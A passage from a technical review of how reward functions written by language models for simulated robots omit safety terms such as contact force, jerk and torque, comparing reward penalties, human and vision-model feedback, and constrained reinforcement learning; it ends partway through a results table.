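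The pick-and-place reward has no safety term. The sliding reward penalizes large actions, but only weakly. An action in these tasks is four numbers between −1 and 1, so its size can't exceed 2 and the penalty can't exceed 0.02 per step. Leaving the object 2 centimeters farther from the target lowers the reward by the same amount as that maximum penalty.

The students also ran a Eureka-style search with the same model. They counted an action violation when an action's size exceeded a fixed limit and a jerk violation when the action rate exceeded another, but they don't give either limit. The table shows the results, in percent, over 100 test episodes per policy.

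| Method | Pick and place: success | Action violations | Jerk violations | Sliding: success | Action violations | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot reward | 37 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 14 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Eureka-style reward | 52 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 64 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Policy kept close to a reference policy | 93 | 23.3 | 57.5 | 58 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Lowest of three generated rewards | 4 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 52 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
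| Added physics penalties | 3 | 59.2 | 0.1 | 62 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Revision raised success and reduced action violations in both tasks, but in sliding, jerk violations rose from 8.8% to 14.3%. The single-shot policy wasn't necessarily safer, because it rarely completed the task and so may have had fewer occasions to move abruptly. Comparing violations in successful episodes only would have helped show whether it moved gently or just failed at the task. The students don't print the revised rewards, so the drop in action violations could come from a new penalty or from a better task reward.

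One of the two middle methods penalized the policy for departing from a reference policy that had learned from success alone. It reached 93% success in pick and place, but had jerk violations on more than half of the steps. The other method gave the robot the lowest of three generated rewards at each step. Its arm had no jerk violations in pick and place, but it almost never delivered the object.

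These numbers are rough. With 100 test episodes per policy, the 95% interval for the rise from 37% to 52% runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points, and it doesn't account for variation between training runs. The students don't report how many times they repeated each training run. They list safety-prompting experiments among their contributions but give no results from them.

### Adding physics penalties to the Fetch rewards

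The students also tried to repair the rewards by hand. They subtracted a penalty for each quantity v that exceeded its limit τ:

λ · max(0, v − τ)²

The penalized quantities included action size, jerk, object speed and acceleration, drops, and slamming the object into the table. The next table shows the success rate at three values of the weight λ.

| Weight λ | Pick and place: success (%) | Sliding: success (%) |
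|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 47 |
| 1 | 3 | 62 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |

At a weight of 1, the sliding policy succeeded about as often as the Eureka-style one (62% against 64%), with a quarter as many action violations and a third as many jerk violations. This is the project's best evidence that added penalties can make motion calmer without hurting task success. The same weight severely reduced success on pick and place. The students suggest that the penalties suppressed the contact, lifting and corrective movements that grasping requires. The penalty on drops may have contributed, since the robot could avoid it by never lifting the object.

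The sliding results also suggest that training was noisy. Success was lower with the weak penalty than with one 10 times as strong, which is hard to explain except by chance. A gap of 15 points between two policies in this project is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The strangest result was in pick and place, where action violations rose from 15.5% to 59.2% of steps after large actions were penalized. Jerk violations were almost zero, so the arm must have been holding large commands nearly constant. The squared penalty only weakly discourages this. With a weight of 1, an action that exceeds its limit by 0.1 reduces the reward by only 0.01 but counts as a full violation. The students report how often the arm exceeded the limit but not by how much.

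Violation rates are reported only for a penalty weight of 1, so the sweep shows how increasing the weight affects success but not how much it reduces violations.

### Why command size and jerk are poor measures of force

Both of the project's safety measures come from the commands sent to the arm, whereas damage usually depends on what happens at the point of contact. Suppose a moving part of mass m hits a surface at speed v, and the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness k. If all the motion energy goes into compressing the spring by a distance x, then ½mv² = ½kx², and the peak force is

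F = kx = v√(mk)

A 2-kilogram part moving at 0.5 meters per second would hit a soft pad with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per meter with a force of about 32 newtons. On a surface 100 times as stiff, the force would be about 316 newtons. The same commands could precede both impacts, and the action and jerk counts would then be the same.

Jerk can also make a more harmful motion look safer than a less harmful one, because an arm that shakes in empty air has many jerk violations while a gripper that presses steadily on a table has none. The students also recorded object speed, drops and table slams, which measure harm more directly, but left the results out of their report for brevity.

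*ContactRL* (2025) tests human-written rewards on an arm meant to work in contact with people, and measures contact force directly. When the reward covered only reaching the target, the force exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs. Adding a force term reduced this to 13% without slowing the task. A jerk penalty evened out the arm's speed, but the arm could still approach the target too abruptly. With the full reward, which also had a term for proximity, the force exceeded 50 newtons in only 0.2% of runs. This is strong evidence that leaving out a force term can cause hard contact in that task.

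A robot can succeed at a task in nearly every run and still use excessive force in most of them. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for checking robot behavior against written requirements, tested two models that control a simulated arm from camera images and instructions. One model turned on a stove and put a moka pot on it in 49 of 50 runs, and the other did so in all 50. Contact force exceeded a limit of 140 newtons in 42 of the first model's successes and 47 of the second's, always while a finger pressed the stove button. Neither model learned from reward code written by a language model, so these figures show only that success rates are a poor measure of force.

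*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the Fetch tasks, smooths out brief impacts, so the size of a reported force partly depends on the software. A reading of several kilonewtons, such as the one Bhamidipaty and colleagues found in their patient-care task, is alarming whatever the exact figure, but a difference between 130 and 150 newtons might disappear in another simulator.

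### Smoothness in legged robots

Joint acceleration is a better measure than change in commands because it describes how the robot actually moves. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared joint acceleration across policies for a simulated humanoid, using three training runs per reward. Its method, also called PhySA, adjusts the physical penalties during training. The last column is the total reward under the benchmark's own formula.

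| Reward | Average joint acceleration | Average episode length (steps) | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1,015 | 186.2 | 879.2 |
| Text2Reward | 944 | 116.4 | 625.9 |
| Plain task reward | 933 | 126.9 | 667.2 |
| PhySA | 693 | 73.7 | 322.4 |

Neither generated reward produced smoother motion than the plain one. The Eureka policy had the highest total reward and the longest episodes, but also the roughest motion, and it didn't walk. After longer training, its legs still oscillated in place, and its body ended less than 3 millimeters from where it started. The benchmark gives a bonus of 5 per step for staying upright, and the generated reward had no penalty for standing still.

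PhySA produced the smoothest policy, but it was not clearly the safest. Its episodes lasted only about 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.9 for the plain reward, and when an episode in this benchmark ends early, it is normally because the robot fell. Ranking the policies by joint acceleration alone would put the one that fell soonest first. The improvement in smoothness also did not carry over to a second simulator.

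Joint acceleration doesn't track torque reliably either. In a separate comparison based on a single training run, PhySA's policy used 43% less mechanical power than a baseline and its joints moved 35% more slowly, but its torque was 6% higher. Measured joint acceleration also depends on the simulator's settings. When Fu and colleagues retrained with a coarser physics time step, joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold, although the policy issued commands at the same rate. They attribute much of this to spikes at contact that the finer step had averaged out. A fixed limit on joint acceleration would therefore flag very different numbers of violations in the two setups.

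Low energy use also doesn't establish that a robot moves safely. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, GPT-5.5 wrote Text2Reward-style reward code for a simulated four-legged robot. At a target speed of 0.3 meters per second, the robot survived every test, matched the speed, and used about a quarter less energy per unit of weight and distance than one trained with a human-written reward. But it stepped rapidly and its body bounced up and down. The evaluation didn't measure torque or foot impact, so it's unclear whether this bouncing would harm the hardware. With a second version of the generated reward, meant to produce particular gaits, every run ended early at 1.9 meters per second and above.

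### Collisions and near misses

Collisions are easier to interpret than jerk, but benchmarks often count them as task failures, so they are a poor test of harms that success rates don't measure.

*EvoNav* also measures a hazard that doesn't end the task. A simulated robot crosses a crowd of up to 20 people, who avoid one another but not the robot. Each episode ends in success, a collision or a timeout. The intrusion time ratio is the share of time the robot spends in places where people are about to walk. The policies below use the same network and training procedure and differ only in their rewards. CARD, like Eureka, is an earlier method for generating reward code.

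| Reward | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 89.35 | 7.88 | 4.18 |
| Eureka | 86.71 | 10.03 | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35 | 6.12 | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22 | 4.47 | 7.71 |

The EvoNav reward beat the human-written one on success and collisions, but its robot intruded on people's paths 84% more. All three generated rewards raised intrusions by more than 70%. In an easier version of the test, where people don't change their goals midway, intrusions more than doubled.

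One would expect this from selection by task score, because a collision ends the run, but cutting across someone's path doesn't lower the score if the person gets past unharmed. EvoNav's first-stage screening rules rank candidates by success, then progress, then collisions, and include no rule for intrusions.

The evolved rewards do penalize the robot for being close to people, and the penalty grows as the distance shrinks, so a missing safety term is not the whole explanation either. The penalty uses only people's current positions, whereas the intrusion measure accounts for where they are going. Someone checking the code for a proximity penalty would find one and could easily miss the problem.

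*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports high collision rates for generated rewards in simulated driving. The rate was 0.767 for REvolve, a method that evolves reward code with a language model, and 0.930 for its automatic variant. DriveVLM-RL's own system, which uses a vision-language model to judge danger from camera images, had a rate of 0.190 with similar or better route completion. REvolve was a baseline in a competing project's comparison, and more careful tuning might narrow the gap. Still, these rates suggest that a generated driving reward can be badly unsafe even when collisions are an obvious concern.

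*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses a stricter scoring method for racing agents. The task description specifies an agent that wins while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The evaluation measures how long the agent touches other cars and how long it spends off the course. If either time exceeds its limit, the agent is scored as finishing last, however fast it drives. The limits come from the worst of five agents trained with an expert-written reward.

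All 10 agents from the full system met these limits, as did 8 of 10 from a Text2Reward-style version. When a language model's comments replaced human feedback, only 3 of 10 did. The best agent from this last group still finished about as close to the leader as the expert-designed agent did, with an average distance of 320 meters compared with 318. Ranking the systems by speed alone would have hidden most of the difference between them. Contact in a video game is only loosely like contact with a robot, but the scoring rule would transfer directly, since a robot that exceeds a force limit could score zero for that run.

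### From violation rates to omissions and damage

A violation rate describes one policy trained on one reward function. It doesn't show how often a language model leaves out a safety term or what caused a violation. The single-shot Fetch policies had action violations on 34.1% of steps without an action penalty and 15.6% with one, but the two figures come from different tasks. To isolate the effect of an omission, researchers would have to add the missing term to the same reward, retrain, and compare the robots at similar success rates.

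One reward function per condition is also too few. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for a grid world where an agent finds a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points across generated rewards but only 0.3 across repeated training with the same reward. In simulated robot tasks, differences between training runs and unexplained variation mattered more. A study of unsafe robot motion therefore needs several generated rewards and several training runs for each, and the Fetch project reports neither.

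Wang and colleagues also show why existing checks on generated rewards tend to miss physical harm. One of their rules flags a reward function when the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The rule can catch an agent that walks in circles to collect a small bonus for each forward step, as happened with one of their generated rewards. But it would not flag a robot arm that slams every object into place, because the arm has both a high reward and a high success rate. Their main measures are success and total reward, with no separate score for safety.

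A better evaluation would compare the safety of successful runs. *SafeVLA-Bench* pairs successful runs that differ in safety. Training a policy to prefer the safer run in each pair made it safer, even though it already succeeded almost every time. The same comparison would work for generated rewards, with separate measurements of contact force, torque and movement of nearby objects. None of the studies of generated rewards discussed here reports how much the robot disturbed nearby objects.

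Even accurate force measurements would not show whether a press caused damage. In *SPECOLA*, most presses above 140 newtons were brief but others were sustained, and a simple count does not distinguish between them. The revised requirement keeps force below 280 newtons at all times and allows it to stay above 140 newtons for at most half a second. Whether either kind of press would crack a button or wear out a finger joint depends on the materials and the number of repetitions, and these simulations do not model fracture or wear.

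## Corrections by people and models that watch the robot

A person who watches the trained robot can point out faults that the safety instruction didn't anticipate, and the language model can then write the missing reward term. People have done this with Eureka and Text2Reward, and in a newer system a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, watches the robot instead. The published experiments show that this corrects faults visible in a video, such as a strange gait, but none of them measured whether it also reduces torque or contact force.

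### Five versions of a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues tried using human comments to improve Eureka's humanoid because a natural running gait is hard to express as a fitness function. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the automatic statistics. The researchers kept the comments colloquial so that people without technical expertise could write them.

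| Version | What GPT-4 wrote | What the person commented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reward for forward speed, with penalties for energy use, joint limits and falling | The robot does something like a forward squat jump |
| 2 | Added rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping | The legs alternate, but the robot walks like a duck with its torso very low |
| 3 | Doubled the upright reward, and added a height reward and a low-torso penalty | The robot hops forward on one foot |
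| 4 | Added penalties for uneven leg use and fast rotation, but left out the height reward and the low-torso penalty | The low-torso penalty is gone and should come back |
| 5 | Restored the low-torso penalty | None |

The first three comments show why watching the robot helps. Few users would think to rule out squat jumps in a prompt, but a person watching can easily see that the robot is squat jumping instead of running. The comments didn't have to name reward terms, because GPT-4 identified terms that might fix each fault. But its fixes led to new faults, so the person had to keep watching after every round of training.

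The fourth comment is about the code rather than the robot's motion, so the person had evidently read the new version and noticed the missing penalty. Someone who saw only videos would not have caught the omission unless the duck walk had returned.

The same revision also removed the height reward, which even this reader missed or didn't mind. Nobody asked for it back, and the fifth version doesn't have it. A short program that lists the terms removed between versions would have flagged both losses.

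### A reward for joints near their limits

The code also contains an apparent fault that the person's comments never mention. To reward alternating legs, GPT-4 used the difference between the first two joint positions in the observation array. Ma and colleagues print a joint list for another version of the humanoid, and its first two joints are both in the waist. If the running humanoid uses the same order, this term doesn't measure the legs at all. The person still saw the legs alternate in the second round, so a viewer would have had no reason to suspect the term.

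Whichever joints these are, the formula is a problem. Call their scaled positions a and b, where −1 is a joint's lower limit and 1 is its upper limit. In the last two versions, the leg terms add up to

|a − b| − |a + b − 1|

This sum reaches its maximum of 1 when one joint is at its upper limit and the other is anywhere in the lower half of its range. That adds as much reward as an extra meter per second of forward speed. The joint-limit penalty has little effect on this because it starts only above 0.99. With a joint at 0.98, the sum can still reach 0.96 without triggering the penalty.

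GPT-4 added the second half of this formula to correct the hopping. A comment about a visible fault led to code that rewards holding a joint close to its stop. Ma and colleagues don't report joint positions, so it is unclear whether the trained robot did this.

### The comparison by 20 viewers

After the last revision, Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the humanoid trained with the best reward from the automatic search. The students had varying familiarity with reinforcement learning and were not involved in the research. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues also describe its gait as safer and more stable.

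This is good evidence that the fitness function left out something people care about, since a score based on distance would have ranked the two robots in the opposite order. The process also needed only five reward functions, compared with 80 in one automatic search. But every viewer compared the same two robots, so the study can't show how often comments would produce a better gait.

The students' comparison is weaker evidence about safety, because they chose the robot they preferred and nobody measured torque, impacts or joint-limit violations. The two robots also differed in more than the comments. Unlike the published reward from the automatic search, the reward in the run with comments already penalized joint limits before anyone had commented.

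### Text2Reward's feedback experiments

Xie and colleagues illustrate Text2Reward's feedback loop with a robot that has to push a chair to a marked position. After watching a video, the user adds "keep the chair standing." In the illustration's code, the robot can earn a bonus of 2 for having its gripper close to the chair if the chair tilts less than 36 degrees from vertical. At 36 degrees or more, the code sets this part of the reward to −5.

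The correction addresses only the fault the user described. The robot still loses no reward if the chair rocks to 30 degrees or the gripper dents the backrest. The example is only an illustration. In the chair task that Xie and colleagues actually ran, the instruction already included keeping the chair upright.

They tested feedback on two other tasks. In the first, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another. They started with three reward functions from the basic prompt and three from the prompt with a worked example, then gave two rounds of feedback on each. The success rate of the functions from the worked-example prompt rose from zero to nearly 100%. The functions from the basic prompt improved less, which suggests that feedback works better when the first version is already close to working.

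In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot had to lie down but lay upside down. A viewer's feedback was that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up," and after retraining the robot lay that way. The original instruction hadn't specified an orientation, so the viewer supplied this implicit constraint after seeing the robot violate it.

Xie and colleagues wrote the feedback themselves, using only the videos and a graph of training progress. They knew the system well, so ordinary users might write less helpful comments. Neither experiment involved a hazard. The examples closest to safety, the falling chair and the cabinet door, are hypothetical.

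### The Reward Design Agent

Watching every trained robot takes a person's time. In the Reward Design Agent (RDA), Lee and colleagues have GPT-5 watch instead. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a box and placing both hands on it.
2. It writes four reward functions for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task, using the subtasks as a guide.
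3. The system trains a policy on each function and records three runs of each policy.
4. GPT-5 examines images from each run together with the values of the reward terms. It describes the robot's behavior in each subtask, notes anything unnatural or unintended, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and it then revises the code.

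The search runs for five rounds. The score in the fourth step also determines which reward function is kept, so a visible fault can count against a candidate even if the robot completes the task.

In one published example, a humanoid had to push a box to a target, and the first policy leaned its torso against the box. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and reworded the subtask to require both palms on the box throughout the push. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact score of the worse-placed hand, so pushing with the torso earned much less.

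#### Instruction alignment and success

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a charger, and four humanoid tasks: pushing an object, delivering a package, going through a door and shooting a basketball. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure instruction alignment, they had a different model, GPT-4.1, rate how closely each video matched the instruction on a five-point scale. It rated five videos per policy, four times each, and they converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1.

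| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka-style search | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success signal only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's robots followed the instructions more closely but succeeded slightly less often than those from the Eureka-style search. The package task shows why success and alignment with the instructions need separate measures. RDA's humanoid was already delivering the package in an early round, when its alignment score was only 0.30. Later revisions raised the score to 0.68.

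Visual analysis seems to account for most of the gain. Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to the Eureka-style search one at a time on the charger and package tasks. Adding visual analysis raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, and then adding the subtasks raised it only to 0.84.

The basketball result is a reason to be careful with these scores. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's humanoid a perfect alignment score of 1.00, but its success rate was zero. The rating was probably wrong, because the instructions reserve the top score for videos in which the robot achieves every goal, and Lee and colleagues observed that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. Without this task, RDA's lead in humanoid alignment shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. Lee and colleagues report no check of GPT-4.1's ratings against human ones.

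#### Whether RDA judges safety

None of RDA's prompts mentions safety. The instructions for GPT-4.1 list goal completion, correct actions and the order of steps. GPT-5 also checks for unnatural or unintended behavior, such as crawling or loss of balance, so it could report a violent motion if it detected one.

A hazard therefore lowers the rating mainly when the instruction rules it out. The Eureka-style humanoid scored poorly for throwing the package because the instruction required it to maintain contact. If the instruction had only been to get the package to the target, the same throw might have received a high rating. RDA is good at enforcing stated requirements, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether it finds requirements that the user leaves out.

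Even a stated requirement can be hard to judge from images. The full instruction for the package task includes regulating the force the humanoid applies. GPT-5 scored this subtask 0.5 because the box slowed down near the target, but a box can slow down even if the push wasn't gentle.

The reward code has the same gap. It gives a bonus when the box moves at about 0.4 meters per second, and it calculates hand "contact" from each hand's position, not from force. The robot's code includes a function that reads its motor forces, but GPT-5's first reward function never calls it.

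### What a video leaves out

A light press and a crushing one can look identical. On a surface with a stiffness of 200,000 newtons per meter, like the one in the earlier impact example, a force of 30 newtons makes a dent 0.15 millimeters deep, and a force of 300 newtons makes one 1.5 millimeters deep. A viewer would have to notice a difference of little more than a millimeter, often behind the gripper. When a knee motor strains against its stop, the viewer sees no movement at all.

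Short and rare events are also easy to miss. GPT-5 receives 20 images per query. If these cover a full humanoid episode of 500 steps, they are 25 steps apart, and a brief impact can fall between two of them. Each policy also has only three recordings. If a robot hits the table hard in 2% of its runs, there is a 94% chance that none of the three shows it.

Feedback also comes too late to prevent the first fault, since a person can comment on a real robot's fall only after it happens. A fault in simulation mostly wastes computing time, but that can be a lot. A full RDA search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours of processing on graphics chips.

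Viewers may also reward motion that only looks safe. People might take a slow, smooth gait for a gentle one even if the robot's motors are close to overheating. An automatic search can make this worse. RDA trains up to 40 reward functions per humanoid task and keeps those with the highest scores, which favors policies whose faults GPT-5 missed. Models may also miss faults that people would catch. In the Gran Turismo experiment, far fewer racing agents stayed within the limits when a language model gave the feedback than when people did.

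Showing the viewer measured torque and contact force along with the video could fix part of this. RDA already gives GPT-5 the value of each reward term alongside the images, and it could add these measurements in the same way, even when the reward has no term for them. A person could watch the video next to a graph of the same measurements. Either viewer could then report that a gripper that looks calm is pressing with 300 newtons, and the language model could add the missing penalty. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and neither did Eureka or Text2Reward.

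## Reward penalties compared with enforced limits

Even if the reward code includes every necessary penalty, each with a sensible shape and weight, the robot could still exceed a limit, because a penalty only makes a violation less rewarding. For stricter enforcement, the training method can raise the penalty until violations fall below a set level, or the controller can block any command that would break the limit.

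| Method | What happens when the robot would exceed a limit | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The robot loses some reward | The weight |
| Constraint during training | The weight rises if violations exceed a bound on average | The bound |
| Limit in the controller | The controller changes or blocks the command | The limit, and a way to predict violations |

### Constrained reinforcement learning

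Constrained reinforcement learning separates the task from the harm. The reward function measures the task, and one or more cost functions measure harms, such as impacts per minute. Training looks for the policy π that

maximizes J_R(π), subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every cost i

J_R(π) is the expected total reward, J_Cᵢ(π) is the expected value of cost i, and bᵢ is the bound on that cost. A common way to solve the problem is to combine everything into one quantity:

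L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λᵢ (J_Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ)

Each λᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. It rises while the cost is above its bound and falls while the cost is under it, but never below zero.

In the invented humanoid example, the gentle gait has two knee impacts a minute and the violent one has 40. The gentle gait scores higher only if the penalty weight is above about 0.011. The designer has to find such a weight for a fixed penalty, but a constraint only needs a bound, say five impacts a minute, and training adjusts the weight, called a multiplier. The multiplier starts at zero, so the violent gait scores higher at first. If each update adds 0.0002 for every impact above the bound, the violent gait's 35 excess impacts raise the multiplier by 0.007 per update, and it passes 0.011 on the second. If someone later doubled the reward for speed, the multiplier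 would rise further to compensate.

In the same example, the gentle gait has three fewer impacts than the bound allows, so the multiplier now falls by 0.0006 per update, and after six updates the violent gait scores higher again. Training usually changes a policy gradually, which makes such swings milder, but the final policy still needs its own test. The bound also applies to an average, so a robot with no impacts in nine runs and 50 a minute in the tenth meets a bound of five.

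*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot models that follow instructions, uses a multiplier of this kind to avoid relying on a hand-chosen weight.

A bound is also easier to choose than a weight because it has a physical meaning. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a child-sized humanoid called BRUCE to walk with a bound on its energy use, which they tightened in stages. The real robot used about 2.3 times less energy with this policy than with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with energy terms in the reward. It also took lighter steps and shook less. This is good evidence that a constraint can work on hardware, but energy use isn't a measure of safety, and a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

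### Joint limits in a task that rewards speed

Penalties face their hardest test when the task rewards motion close to the limit. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, trained a simulated arm with seven joints to move all of them as fast as possible. The best strategy is to swing each joint from one end of its range to the other. They compared three ways of keeping the arm within its limits:

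- A hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded its position or speed limit.
- A soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of either limit.
- An enforced limit allowed the policy to choose only accelerations that kept every joint within its limits.

The table shows the results over 1,000 five-second trajectories for each policy. The policies issued commands either 20 or 240 times a second.

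| Method | Average speed, normalized (20 per second) | Trajectories with a violation | Average speed, normalized (240 per second) | Trajectories with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Enforced limit | 0.88 | 0.0% | 0.91 | 0.0% |

The hard penalty resembles the joint-limit factor that GPT-4 wrote for the Go1, which also cancels the reward for any step with a violation. The measure is strict, because a single violation in 1,200 commands counts against a trajectory. But some violations were large. With the hard penalty, the highest joint speed was 69% over the limit.

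The enforced limit also produced the fastest motion. The soft penalty discouraged the robot from approaching its limits, where it could earn the most reward. With the limits enforced, the reward could measure speed alone.

To enforce the limits, the method calculates a range of safe accelerations for each joint before every command. The policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1, which selects a point in that range:

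a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 · (a_max − a_min)

Suppose a joint is moving quickly toward its stop and the safe range of accelerations is −5 to −3 radians per second squared. The joint then brakes regardless of what the policy outputs. The calculation of the safe range also accounts for later motion, because an acceleration that breaks no limit now could leave the joint unable to stop in time.

The guarantee covers position, speed, acceleration and jerk. It doesn't cover torque or collisions, which Kiemel and Kröger left to a follow-up method, so an arm could stay within the guaranteed limits and still hit a table. The guarantee also applies to the planned motion, which a physical arm follows only approximately.

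### A penalty that sped up learning

Penalties did much better in an experiment on assembly. Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole with 1 millimeter of clearance. They counted a collision whenever contact force exceeded a set maximum. The reward already favored low force and added 200 for finishing the task. In one version, it also subtracted 10 for breaking a safety limit. (Both figures are before weighting.)

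The penalty reduced collisions in all eight controller designs tested. In the best-performing design, the average number of collisions per training session fell from 206 to 121. The largest drop was from 392 to 183, while another design barely changed, from 457 to 451. One design also learned faster with the penalty, reaching a reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps instead of 20,000. The different reward formulas don't explain the faster learning, because the penalty can only lower the score for the same behavior.

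The results probably differ from those of the speed task because a collision here ends the attempt, so the robot must avoid collisions to succeed. A penalty helps it learn sooner what to avoid. In the speed task, avoiding the limits reduces the reward. Eureka's humanoid running task is more like the speed task, because the humanoid's score keeps rising with distance.

Even in the assembly task, the penalty left many collisions. When Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained a real arm to fit a ring onto a bolt, the two best designs averaged 34 and 45 collisions per session. A separate fail-safe protected the hardware. It checked each command before the arm moved, and kept the arm still if it couldn't reach the commanded position or would have to move a joint too fast to get there. It also ended the attempt if contact force passed the maximum, but this check worked only after a collision had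 begun.

### Violations early in training

A robot can learn from a penalty only after incurring it, which matters most when the robot learns on real hardware. In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) studied an arm that learns from camera images, 10 demonstrations and its own trial and error. In simulation, they added a torque penalty to an earlier method, MoDem, and varied its weight over three orders of magnitude. The penalty sometimes reduced torque later in training, but it never prevented a large spike when the robot began to explore. In the hardest task, turning a bottle upright in the hand, the penalty stopped the robot from learning at all.

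Simple enforced limits were not enough either. The real arm had fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque in all of these experiments, but with the original MoDem it still pushed too hard against a ramp and triggered a safety fault within its first two exploratory attempts. Lancaster and colleagues note that tight limits can leave a robot too weak for the task, while loose ones allow unsafe actions.

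MoDem-V2 changes how the robot explores. It starts with actions close to the demonstrations, gradually shifts to its own plans, and lowers the scores of plans whose value is uncertain. In simulation, it generally had fewer violations than MoDem, but still had some. On the real arm, it improved on its starting policy in all four tasks with about two hours of training data or less.

### Constraints as Rewards

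If constraints remove the need to tune penalties, they might also replace the task reward. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, tried this with Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs that has to stand up from an arbitrary pose. They set the reward to zero and described the whole task with five kinds of constraint:

- The legs must end close to their target positions.
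- The robot must not fall down.
- Its body must not touch the floor.
- No hip joint may turn faster than 2.0 radians per second.
- The body must end level.

The multipliers started at zero and adjusted automatically. The multiplier for falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The one for a level body rose, then dropped once the robot learned to meet that constraint. On the real robot, the policy succeeded from all 19 starting poses, nine of which were harder than those in the simulated tests.

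In simulation, policies trained with five hand-written rewards didn't reach the upright pose, but one trained with only the first two constraints did. Ishihara and colleagues don't rule out that another reward could work. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since PPO-Lagrangian, which worked best for BRUCE, failed to learn this task.

They then added the safety constraints one at a time. The values are averages over 10 simulated runs.

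| Constraints | Body contact with floor (%) | Peak joint speed (radians per second) | Final sideways tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pose and falling | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Body contact added | 0.1 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Leg swing added | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Level body added | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.06 |

Adding the constraint on body contact nearly tripled the peak joint speed. The robot may have kept its body off the floor by swinging its legs harder, which no constraint yet discouraged. Adding a constraint on leg speed reduced the peak to 1.1. Constraining one harm can therefore worsen another that no constraint covers.

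The table also shows that this kind of enforcement is approximate. The bound on body contact was zero, but with all five constraints in place, contact was still 0.6%, about the same as before that constraint was added. The differences are small and come from only 10 runs, but they are a reason to measure each constrained quantity after training.

Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining a reward with constraints for tasks such as running as fast as possible, since speed has no natural bound. A language model could then write the reward for speed, while the constraints come from people or another prompt.

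### Cost functions written by language models

A language model can also write the cost function. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in the most detail. Its system, PROCO, learns from recorded data that contains no violations, as might happen if a person always stopped the robot before it hit anything. Such data includes states where the robot hasn't yet violated a limit but can no longer avoid doing so, such as a cart rolling toward a wall too fast to stop. A policy that learns only from these recordings can't recognize the danger.

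PROCO works as follows:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives a written safety constraint and a description of the robot's observations. The prompt asks for code that labels each observation safe or unsafe and is "a little more conservative" than the constraint.
2. The system runs the code on 100 examples known to be unsafe, and the code should flag all of them. It should also flag 10% to 30% of the safe recordings, which creates a buffer around the danger.
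3. If the code fails either test, the model receives the result and tries again, with up to 10 queries in total. All of this happens before any policy training.
4. A learned model of the robot's motion predicts what could happen after each recorded state. The cost function labels the predictions, and the system learns which states lead to violations.

In one task, the robot had to stay at least 0.3 meters from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first version of the code checked for hazards within 0.3 meters and flagged only 2% of the safe recordings. The second used 0.6 meters and flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 meters.

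In another task, a walking robot had a speed limit of 2.3415. Code with a threshold 5% below the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe examples, and a threshold 10% below caught 99. The model then widened the margin to 15%. The extra margin was necessary because the observation gives the speed only at the end of each time step and can miss a higher speed earlier in the step.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks. The table gives average results for PROCO combined with FISOR, an existing method. They counted a normalized cost of 1 or less as safe.

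| Method | Normalized cost | Normalized reward |
|---|---|---|
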